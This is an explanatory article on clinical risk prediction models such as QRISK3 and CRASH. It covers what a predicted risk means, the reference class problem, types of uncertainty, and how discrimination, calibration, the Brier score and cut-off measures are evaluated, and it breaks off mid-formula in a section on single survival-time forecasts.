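# Calibrated risk predictions in clinical decisions, and why single-number forecasts mislead

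## What does a predicted risk say about one patient?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or an AI system that estimates the probability of a health outcome from a patient's characteristics. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as a stroke or a return to hospital. The estimated probability is the patient's predicted risk, which most tools show as a percentage. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) say that thousands of new models are produced each year and judge the vast majority unfit for clinical use, for reasons such as small samples and little testing on new patients. The few that reach the clinic influence who gets a statin and what doctors tell the families of intensive care patients.

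Many models are regression equations that give each characteristic a fixed weight. Others use machine learning. An AI that predicts heart attacks up to a decade ahead has just been approved for use in Britain's National Health Service, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026). All these models produce the same kind of number.

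### Two models and their outputs

General practices in England use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Under *Identifying adults who are likely to be at high risk*, a quality standard from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), practices should use QRISK3, or its predecessor QRISK2 if their software lacks the newer version. Users of the public QRISK calculator enter a person's age, sex, ethnicity, postcode (a stand-in for deprivation), smoking status, cholesterol, blood pressure, height and weight. They also enter diabetes status, family history, and other conditions and drugs, such as atrial fibrillation and steroid tablets.

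The weights come from Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. They followed the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins at the start, and counted 363,565 who went on to develop the disease. For each characteristic they estimated how much faster or slower events arrive in people who have it. Men on steroid tablets, for instance, have events at 1.58 times the rate of otherwise similar men of average age. The formula adds the weights into a score and converts the score into a ten-year risk:

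risk = 1 − S^exp(score)

Here S is the share of people with baseline characteristics who stay free of the disease for ten years, and exp(score) is the patient's event rate divided by the event rate of people with those characteristics.

CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, needs much less. The *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* list its inputs: age, the score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a rating of consciousness), whether the pupils react to light, and whether the patient has a major injury elsewhere in the body. A fuller version adds findings from a head scan, such as bleeding or a shift of the brain's midline. Its developers worked from 10,008 patients in a clinical trial of the same name, which recruited in poor and rich countries alike. The tool estimates the risk of death within 14 days and the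 risk of an unfavourable outcome, meaning death or severe disability, at six months. It uses logistic regression, so the conversion from score to risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Riley and colleagues ran the tool for a hypothetical 54-year-old. It returned a 59% risk of an unfavourable outcome, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The 59% corresponds to a score of about 0.36, on a scale where a score of 0 gives a risk of 50%.

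### What "30%" means

If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dying within five years, Riley and colleagues suggest the doctor might say that of 100 people with the same characteristics, we would expect 30 to die within five years and 70 to be alive. Nobody knows which group the patient will be in. In QRISK's own description, the score is likewise the average risk of people who share the risk factors entered on the form.

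The statement holds only if predicted risks match the frequencies doctors later observe, a property called calibration. "Same" also refers only to recorded characteristics. The QRISK3 form has no question about diet or exercise, so the 100 people include some who run every morning and some who seldom leave the house. Patients may also leave cholesterol or blood pressure blank. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) explain in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* that the calculator then fills the gap with an average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. A man with high cholesterol who has never had a test therefore gets the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar man with average cholesterol.

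A percentage can be ambiguous when a tool doesn't name the group it refers to. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues entered a 54-year-old woman's details into a calculator for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. The calculator returned "30.9%" and the label "low risk". They found that this could mean that about 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of her time asleep. A doctor could reasonably order different tests for each reading. A sentence beginning "out of 100 patients" would remove the ambiguity, though Gray and colleagues warn that it still gives an average when the decision concerns one person.

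### The reference class problem

A predicted risk describes the outcomes of a group of patients, called its reference class. Every patient belongs to many groups, such as men of 48, men of 48 who smoke, and men of 48 who smoke and have migraine. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a truly individual risk does not exist, because a different set of predictors gives a different reference class and so a different risk.

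The QRISK3 paper shows how particular patients' predicted risks change with the predictors used. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues computed risks from the QRISK2 predictors, then added new conditions and drugs, and then added a measure of how much a patient's blood pressure varies between readings. The differences matter because they can move a patient across the decision threshold, the risk above which doctors judge treating better than not treating. Following the NICE guidance of the time, the developers counted a risk of 10% or more as high.

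| Patient | QRISK2 predictors | New conditions and drugs added | Blood pressure variability added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 48, light smoker, migraine, steroid tablets | 6.4% | 11% | 11% |
| Man, 45, type 2 diabetes, erectile dysfunction | 8.3% | 9.9% | 13% |
| Woman, 61, severe mental illness, antipsychotic drug | 9.4% | 13% | 15% |
| Man, 48, treated high blood pressure, migraine | 9.2% | 11% | 9.5% |

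The last man's predicted risk crosses the threshold and then crosses back, with no change in his health. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues chose these patients because their predictions cross the threshold, which most people's do not. Among the 2.67 million patients on whom they tested the models, the added conditions and drugs moved 0.5% of the low-risk group above the threshold and 2.4% of the high-risk group below it. Such changes are much more common close to the threshold. Pate and colleagues rebuilt the models on a different database and looked at women whose predicted risk was between 9% and 10% with the QRISK2 predictors. With the QRISK3 predictors, 21% of them rose above the threshold. Of the women between 10% and 11%, 43% fell below it.

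Pate and colleagues then added alcohol abuse, anxiety, the number of recent prescriptions, region and calendar year, and replaced the averages used for missing measurements with better estimates. Among the women whose predicted risk had started between 9% and 10%, the middle 95% of predictions now ran from 4.4% to 16.3%. A standard measure of how well each model ranked patients rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, so a developer looking at that measure alone would have had little reason to prefer one model to another. Adding the calendar year changed the predictions most. Cardiovascular disease was becoming about 4% rarer each year, so a patient assessed today would have a lower risk than a patient with the same recorded details in 1998.

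More than one risk figure can be correct for the same patient. If 6.4% of men with the first patient's age, smoking habit and blood pressure develop the disease, and 11% of those who also have migraine and take steroids do, then each figure is correct for its group. The second figure uses more of what the doctor knows about him, which is a good reason to prefer it. But each extra predictor leaves fewer similar people to learn from, and Riley and colleagues list the number of candidate predictors among the things that make a model's estimates less stable. There is no fixed rule for when to stop adding predictors. NIHR Evidence's *cardiovascular disease new ways to detect risk and improve outcomes* describes a new tool called QRISK4, the successor to QRISK3. According to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, QRISK4 adds seven risk factors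 for both sexes, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and learning disability, and two for women, pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression.

### Chance, and doubt about the number

"Uncertainty" can mean two different things, and the CRASH patient illustrates both. Suppose first that the predicted risk of 59% is exactly right. About 59 of every 100 such patients will be dead or severely disabled at six months, but the doctor cannot tell whether this patient will be one of them. This is outcome uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. It remains even when the risk is known exactly, so data on more patients would not remove it.

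The interval from 47.7% to 69.3% describes the uncertainty in the 59% estimate. If the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population, the model's weights would have been slightly different, and so would this patient's predicted risk. This is called estimate uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and a larger sample reduces it. With an interval from 49% to 51%, we could be nearly certain that the patient's risk was about 50%, but the outcome would still be as uncertain as a coin toss.

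Riley and colleagues consider the CRASH interval harmless in this case because every value in it implies a high risk. They contrast it with a hypothetical interval from 8.1% to 89.1%, which would leave a doctor unsure whether the prediction was informative. IMPACT, another widely known tool for the same injury, gives no interval. A family given a prediction of 59% from such a tool cannot know whether the interval around it would contain only high risks or range from low to high.

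Even when a predicted risk comes with an interval, the interval usually reflects only sampling error. It takes the choice of predictors as given, so it leaves out the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues count that choice as a source of uncertainty too, along with differences between hospitals in how staff measure things and which patients they see. In their experiments on ovarian cancer, these sources could far outweigh sampling error. Two models of equal overall quality may put the same patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. Barreñada and colleagues still support using models, because they think a rule that leaves patients better off on average is worth following even if the number it assigns to each patient is uncertain. They object to presenting that number as the patient's personal risk.

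Gray and colleagues distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty differently. They treat how many similar patients have the disease as the aleatory question, and whether this patient has it as the epistemic one. That makes sense in diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or does not, and a better test could show which. It fits the head-injury case less well, because no test on the day of admission can reveal the patient's state six months later.

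### What clinicians see

A point prediction is a forecast given as one value with no range. It can be a label such as "high risk", a single date or duration such as an expected day of discharge, or a bare percentage. The label hides the most, because it leaves out both the risk and the threshold used to assign it. A single date leaves out the spread of dates on which the event could fall. A bare percentage shows that the outcome is uncertain, but not how far to trust the figure. A member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who had given a patient a "70% chance of survival". The member later wondered how reliable the figure was, and thought that an interval around it might have led to different treatment.

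Gray and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2024 to count how common each kind of output is. They included 130 tools that clinicians were using, researchers had tried out in practice, or anyone could open online. Of these, 68 gave a simple probability with no further indication of uncertainty. Six gave a confidence interval, four around a probability and two around a score. Another six expressed risk as a frequency, such as "10 out of 100".

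Labels such as "low risk" were nearly as common as bare probabilities. The review gives the number of tools with labels as 64 in one place and 65 in another, and about half of them also gave a number. Only 35 papers explained how the tool turned a number into a label, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off. One tool applied "low risk" to every probability below 0.5, which would include a patient with a 45% chance of the event.

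Developers' tests of these tools did little to expose the problem. For 96 of the 130, they used the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. A model can do this well even if all its predicted risks are too high. Only one tool, by Kang and colleagues, was tested for whether the uncertainty it displayed affected decisions. It could answer "unsure", and the developers checked whether those answers reduced the number of missed cases.

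The count is now more than two years old, and many tools have appeared since. *CURE-AI*, a 2026 framework for designing decision support, describes current systems as frequently relying on static probabilities, confidence intervals, error bars and heatmaps. This suggests that at least some tools show intervals, but the framework gives no count to compare with the six in 130.

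## What do discrimination and calibration measure?

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed frequencies. Researchers test the two separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

In an invented cohort, a hospital discharges 1,000 patients. For 800 of them the true risk of readmission within 30 days is 10%, and for the other 200 it is 30%. Nobody knows the true risks of real patients, but fixing them here shows how a model that gets every risk exactly right scores on each measure. On average, 80 patients from the larger group and 60 from the smaller one are readmitted, for a total of 140, or 14%.

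### Ranking patients: the AUC

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, also known as the c-statistic or AUROC. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means every patient with the outcome ranks above every patient without it.

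Suppose a model gives each patient in the cohort their true risk. There are 140 × 860 = 120,400 ways to pair a patient who returns with one who does not. The model ranks 60 × 720 = 43,200 of these pairs correctly, giving the patient who returns a risk of 30% and the other 10%. It ranks 80 × 140 = 11,200 pairs the wrong way round. In the remaining 66,000 pairs, both patients have the same predicted risk, and each pair counts as half. The AUC is (43,200 + 33,000) / 120,400 = 0.63.

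No model can expect an AUC above 0.63 in this cohort, because no ranking beats a ranking by true risk. Many readers would still take 0.63 as the mark of a poor model. The figure is low because outcomes remain uncertain even when true risks are known, and 80 of the 140 patients who return come from the low-risk group. Suppose instead that 800 patients had a true risk of 2% and 200 had a true risk of 62%. Again 14% would return, but a model that gave everyone their true risk would have an AUC of 0.90. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that what counts as a high value depends on the field. An AUC of 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is harder.

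The AUC also stays the same when all the risks are too high or too low by the same factor. A model that doubles every risk in the cohort gives 800 patients 20% and 200 patients 60%, so it predicts 280 returns when 140 occur. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUC is still 0.63. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women who had surgery, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then look like a candidate for conservative surgery.

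*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an error of this kind in a test of two cardiovascular models on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so a doctor choosing by AUC would have picked NICE Framingham. But it overestimated risk. At the 20% treatment threshold then in use, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified for treatment under NICE Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2.

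### What readmission models achieve

Models that predict real readmissions have AUCs close to that of the invented cohort. In *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, the best readmission model, an ordinary logistic regression, reached 0.645, while the best models for death reached 0.82 and 0.83. In earlier reviews, readmission models had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 whatever the algorithm, and the established LACE and HOSPITAL scores typically reach 0.60 to 0.68 in new patients.

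Figures for narrower groups of patients tend to be higher. In *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model*, a model for readmission after surgery for endometrial cancer reached 0.71 to 0.72, with nearly ideal calibration in the patients on whom the researchers built it. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* pooled four studies of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and found 0.73 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.76). *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* pooled nine models for patients who had a procedure to open a blocked heart artery and found 0.80, the highest pooled figure. The reviewers rated every study at high risk of bias, so this figure deserves less weight than the others.

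The gap between death and readmission also appears in intensive care. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning* cites work on more than 400 units in which a model for death after discharge reached 0.92 and one for early readmission reached 0.71. The paper attributes the limit on predicting readmission to the outcome itself rather than the amount of data. The comparison is good evidence for this because both figures came from the same kind of records and methods. It does not show that 0.71 is the best possible result, and the paper also cites a readmission model that reached 0.92 on a single hospital database.

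An AUC of 0.65 may therefore mean that chance decides most readmissions, as in the invented cohort, or that the records lack something that matters. The general medicine study attributes much of the difficulty of prediction to unmeasured factors. The AUC alone cannot distinguish these explanations. If adding a new kind of information raises the AUC, the old model was missing something, but if several kinds fail to raise it, chance becomes the more likely explanation.

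### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

**Mean calibration** requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall frequency of the outcome. One measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of all the predicted risks. For the model that doubles every risk, the ratio is 140 / 280 = 0.5. For ADNEX it was 1.23, meaning that 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. The other measure is the calibration intercept. It is the amount *a* by which all predictions must shift to make the total right, on the scale of log odds:

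log odds of the outcome = *a* + log odds of the predicted risk

The log odds of a risk *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An intercept of 0 is ideal, and a negative one means the model overestimates risk. The doubling model has an intercept of about −0.99.

A model can pass this test with badly wrong predictions. Suppose it predicts a 5% risk for the 800 patients whose true risk is 10%, and 50% for the 200 whose true risk is 30%. It predicts 40 + 100 = 140 returns, exactly the right number, but it understates the first group's risk by half and overstates the second group's by two thirds.

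**Weak calibration** adds a condition on how widely the predictions spread. Researchers fit the same equation with a multiplier:

log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

The multiplier *b* is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. In the cohort, the true risks of 10% and 30% are 1.35 apart in log odds and the predictions of 5% and 50% are 2.94 apart, so the slope is 1.35 / 2.94 = 0.46. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. The doubling model has a slope of 0.75, so its predictions are too extreme as well as too high. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a real model with both faults, which predicted blocked coronary arteries. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63.

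The intercept and slope describe the predictions with a straight line, so they do not show a curve. In one of the 2016 simulations, the researchers built a model on 10,000 simulated patients but left out a needed transformation of a blood marker. On those patients the slope was 1 and the intercept 0, yet the predictions were clearly wrong over parts of the range. Standard fitting methods guarantee these perfect values on the data used to build the model, so they count as evidence only when they come from new patients.

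**Moderate calibration** is what most people mean by "calibration": among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30 in 100 have the outcome. Doctors rely on it when they tell a patient what happens to 100 people with the same predicted risk. A moderately calibrated model can still be wrong about recognisable kinds of patient. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 30% and the other 800 have a true risk of 10%. A model identifies only half of the high-risk group, so it predicts 30% for those 100 patients and 12.2% for the other 900. Of those 900, 110 have the outcome (30 high-risk patients and 80 low-risk patients), which is 12.2%, so the model is moderately calibrated. But it understates the risk of the 100 high-risk patients it missed, whose true risk is 30%.

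**Strong calibration** requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the model's predictor values. If the 100 missed patients differ from the rest in a predictor the model uses, such as the number of earlier admissions, the model lacks strong calibration. If they differ only in something the model doesn't use, this doesn't affect its strong calibration. This is the reference class problem again. A model with no predictors, which gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 14%, meets the definition of strong calibration, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding whom to phone after discharge.

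Researchers can almost never check for strong calibration, because many combinations of predictor values contain too few patients. Four predictors with three values each give 81 combinations. In a test on 100 simulated patients, many combinations contained a single person, whose observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. The results remained scattered with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, and became nearly perfect only with 10 million for each. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration a utopia, and think that pursuing it leads developers to build models too complex for their data. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration, and prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no worse, in net benefit (a score that weighs correct treatment against needless treatment), than treating everyone or treating no one.

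Plotting calibration separately for subgroups, such as women before and after menopause in the ADNEX study, is a practical compromise between assessing moderate and strong calibration, although smaller subgroups leave fewer patients to judge by.

### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows moderate calibration by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect agreement gives a diagonal line. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, predicted risks are too high. The doubling model would give two points below the diagonal, one at 20% predicted and 10% observed and the other at 60% predicted and 30% observed.

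Most models give nearly every patient a different risk, and a single patient's outcome is only yes or no, so researchers have to pool patients with similar predictions. Some divide the patients into ten equal groups and plot one point for each. Riley and colleagues show that this can hide errors, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients. Nine of the ten points fell below a predicted risk of 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot had no points at higher risks. A smooth curve fitted to all the individual patients showed that the model overestimated risk when it predicted more than 20%, and most of all at the highest predictions.

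The same example shows why one summary number is not enough. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, which is almost ideal, but the slope was 0.72. A second model, which predicted the return of breast cancer within five years, had the opposite pattern. Its slope of 1.10 was close to ideal, but its ratio of 1.27 meant that it underestimated risk.

A third summary is the integrated calibration index, the average distance between the predicted risks and the curve. It was 0.017 for the heart attack model and 0.109 for the breast cancer model, and would be 0.14 for the doubling model. The index does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or for which patients, and these details can matter more than the size of the index. The heart attack model was wrong mainly about patients whom doctors would treat as high risk anyway. It was accurate for risks between 5% and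 10%, where a change in the prediction might change the treatment.

No real model matches the diagonal exactly, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study in which the researchers knew the true risks, turned the four levels into tolerances:

| Level | Tolerance, added to those above it |
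|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk within 1 percentage point of the truth |
| Weak | Intercept within 0.1 of 0 and slope within 0.1 of 1 |
| Moderate | Integrated calibration index of at most 0.015 |
| Strong (approximately) | 90th percentile of the errors at most 0.03 |

For an outcome that affects 3% of patients, the researchers multiplied the three tolerances on the probability scale by 0.3, because an error of 1 percentage point is large when the average risk is 3%. They also repeated the analysis with every tolerance halved, then with every tolerance doubled. These tolerances are conventions, and a doctor deciding at a threshold of 5% may need stricter ones than a doctor deciding at 40%.

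### Why the curve needs many events

Each part of a calibration curve depends on the patients whose predictions fall near it, and there are often few of them. In the cohort of 1,000, the 200 high-risk patients have a true risk of 30%, but by chance the number who return would normally fall between 47 and 73, or about 24% to 36%. A study of 100 patients would have only 20 at high risk, and between 2 and 10 of them might return. The observed frequency could therefore be as low as 10% or as high as 50%, which could make a perfect model look badly wrong.

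Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrated the problem with a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, observed risks on the calibration curves ranged from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

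A common rule of thumb is to include at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The invented cohort has only 140 readmissions; at a readmission rate of 14%, a hospital would need about 1,430 discharges to reach 200. Riley and colleagues consider the rule too crude because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. For the covid-19 model, they calculated that estimating the AUC precisely would take 347 patients, while estimating the calibration slope precisely would take 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. With 949 patients, the simulated calibration curves still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range, compared with 15 to 20 points at 200 events. They considered a sample of 2,137 patients hard to justify given the cost, because it narrowed the difference only to 5 to 10 points.

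A study can therefore be large enough to establish the AUC but too small to establish calibration. For small studies, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. That is reasonable if readers remember that these would not show a bend in the calibration curve.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Many researchers have used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to judge calibration. It sorts patients into groups, usually ten, by predicted risk and compares the observed and expected events in each. It then combines the differences into a P value. A small P value is evidence that the predictions are wrong.

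The P value depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose that a model overestimates every risk in the cohort by a tenth, predicting 11% and 33% instead of 10% and 30%. If the returns occur exactly in line with the true risks, a test with one group for each predicted risk gives a P value of 0.44 for 1,000 patients and 0.0003 for 10,000 patients with the same mix of risks. A developer with the smaller study could claim that the model fits, and one with the larger study that it fails, although it predicts 10% too many returns in both.

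The P value also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much, and it changes with how patients are grouped. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test and by 2024 were calling it outdated. The ratio of observed to expected events, 0.91 in both studies of the example, is more informative than either P value.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures discrimination and calibration together. It is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% who returns to hospital contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and one who does not return contributes 0.3² = 0.09.

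For a group of patients with the same predicted risk *p*, of whom a proportion *q* have the outcome, the average is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Rearranging gives

Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term measures calibration and is zero when the predicted risk equals the observed frequency. The second term measures refinement. It is small when the model sorts patients into groups where nearly everyone or nearly no one has the outcome, and largest when half of each group does. The score for a whole cohort is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by group size.

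The model that gives each patient the true risk has a calibration part of zero and a refinement part of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.114. Giving everyone 14% scores 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. Doubling every risk adds a calibration part of 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.026, for a total of 0.140, so by this measure the doubling model is worse than using no model and giving everyone 14%.

| Predictions in the cohort | AUC | Returns predicted (140 occur) | Calibration slope | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
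|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks: 10% and 30% | 0.63 | 140 | 1 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Everyone 14% | 0.50 | 140 | cannot be computed | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Doubled: 20% and 60% | 0.63 | 280 | 0.75 | 0.140 | 0.026 | 0.114 |
| Too extreme: 5% and 50% | 0.63 | 140 | 0.46 | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.114 |
| Half the high-risk group missed: 12.2% and 30% | 0.57 | 140 | 1 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |

Statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper because, on average, only the true risks achieve the best score. The AUC is only semi-proper, because wrong risks, such as the doubled ones, can score as well as the true risks but no better.

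The total Brier score is hard to interpret. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) lists five common misreadings, the first being that a perfect model scores 0. A model scores 0 only if it predicts 0% or 100% for every patient and is right each time, which in medicine should raise suspicion of an error. In the cohort, predicting every patient's true risk scores 0.114, only slightly better than the 0.120 from giving everyone the average risk. Some researchers rescale the score so that giving everyone the average risk scores 0 and predicting every outcome correctly with certainty scores 1. On that scale, the true risks score about 0.05.

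The Brier score also depends on the patients. In the cohort with true risks of 2% and 62%, a perfect model would score 0.063, roughly half what a perfect model would score in the original cohort. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population. Even then, the worse model can score better by chance in a small study.

The score also doesn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating risk. A model that adds 10 percentage points to every risk in the cohort and one that subtracts 10 both score 0.124. The second predicts a risk of 0% for 800 patients, and 80 of them return. Hoessly cites a similar example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. Predicting 0% has an expected score of 0.10, and predicting 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, although many people would find the 25% less misleading. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic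 tests* adds that the score can favour a test that rarely raises false alarms when doctors need one that rarely misses a case, and argues that net benefit is better for choosing between tests.

### Measures that need a cut-off

Developers often turn predicted risks into labels and count how many labels are right. Suppose the hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more as high risk. If the predictions equal the true risks, it flags the 200 patients at 30%, of whom 60 return. Sensitivity, the share of returning patients the hospital flags, is 60 / 140 = 43%. Specificity, the share of non-returning patients it does not flag, is 720 / 860 = 84%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, is 30%.

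Of the 1,000 labels, 780 are right, an accuracy of 78%. If the model gave everyone 14%, the hospital would flag nobody and 86% of the labels would be right, so a model that cannot tell patients apart would have the higher accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper when a wrong model can score better on it than the correct one. They show that every classification measure they examined is improper unless the cut-off is 50% or equals the frequency of the outcome. When they adjusted ADNEX to bring its probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, all the strictly proper measures improved, while accuracy and most summaries like it got markedly worse.

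Sensitivity and positive predictive value also depend on the cut-off in real models. *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* used a cut-off of 10%, which gave a sensitivity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 16%, so 84 of every 100 flagged patients were not readmitted within 30 days. That might be acceptable if flagged patients get a phone call after discharge, but it might not be if they get a costly home visit.

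Some researchers object to the AUC for the same reason. They argue that when the outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUC while most of the patients it flags never have the event. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They say the AUC measures ranking whether the outcome is rare or common, while the area under the precision-recall curve changes with the frequency of the outcome and ignores the patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. They are right that the AUC is not flawed for failing to measure the burden of false alarms, but people do often read it as if it measured that burden, as the objectors say.

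### What current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things that every evaluation should report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for patients with and without the outcome

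The F1 score, a popular combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value, was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the preprint's criteria. It is improper, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without weighing the consequences of errors. The preprint does not include the Brier score among its essential measures, but it describes proper overall measures as useful for comparing models on the same data.

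*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is one of two checklists that apply to studies of both regression and machine learning models. Its 27 items cover what researchers should report, including the reasons for the sample size, every performance measure used and why, and results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. In the glossary, Collins and colleagues say that a smoothed curve is the best way to assess calibration. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a study can comply with it and still rely on a poor measure.

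*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. One of its questions is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Others concern sample size and the practice of adding artificial cases of a rare outcome to the training data. This practice can distort predicted risks because the model learns from data in which the outcome is more common than in reality. In the 30-day readmission model, it worsened both performance and calibration. Moons and colleagues want researchers who use such methods to recalibrate the model and test it on data with the real frequency of the outcome.

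Many studies do not follow this advice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models across medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. Calibration is often missing even from studies presented as tests of a model on new patients.

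## Why does a single forecast mislead when chance decides the outcome?

Suppose the hospital in the invented cohort knew every patient's true risk of readmission, which was 10% for 800 patients and 30% for the other 200. If staff wanted a yes-or-no forecast for each patient, the most accurate choice on average would be "will not be readmitted" for all 1,000, because even a patient with a 30% risk will probably not be readmitted. These forecasts would be right for 860 patients, or 86%, but would miss all 140 readmissions.

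The label also hides a difference in risk that staff could use. If nurses had time to phone 200 patients after discharge, they would reach 60 of the 140 who return by picking those at highest risk, but about 28 by picking from a list on which everyone had the same label.

Labels work better when risks are close to 0% or 100%. In the version of the cohort with true risks of 2% and 62%, each of the 200 patients at 62% risk is more likely than not to be readmitted, and labelling them all as readmissions correctly predicts 124 of the 140 that occur. The other 76 patients stay at home, even though their risk was estimated correctly.

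Doctors face the same problem with patients who are near death. In *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, Shiraishi, Kimura and colleagues (2026) studied 357 patients with advanced cancer in a Japanese hospital who had stopped anticancer treatment. They turned each doctor's written forecast into a yes-or-no label for death within 21 days. The label identified 59 (37%) of the 158 patients who died in that time. The Palliative Prognostic Index, a score based on five signs such as delirium and poor food intake, identified 59% but raised more false alarms. Of the 176 patients whom neither method flagged, 44 died within the three weeks, so a nurse who took "no" to mean there was time to arrange care at home would have been wrong about 25% of them.

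Other studies of such labels found similar gaps. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer, doctors who forecast death within a week were right 77% of the time but foresaw only 37% of the deaths that occurred in that week. Some clinicians ask themselves the "Surprise Question", which is whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 68,829 patients and found that the question identified 69% of those who died.

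### A single survival time

Patients with an incurable illness often ask how long they have left, and the simplest answer is one duration, such as 12 months. At best, that number is a correct median, so half of similar patients die sooner and half later. Suppose also that the death rate is constant, meaning that patients who are alive at the start of any month have the same chance of dying during it. The share of patients still alive after *t* months is then

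share alive = 0.5^(*t*/12)

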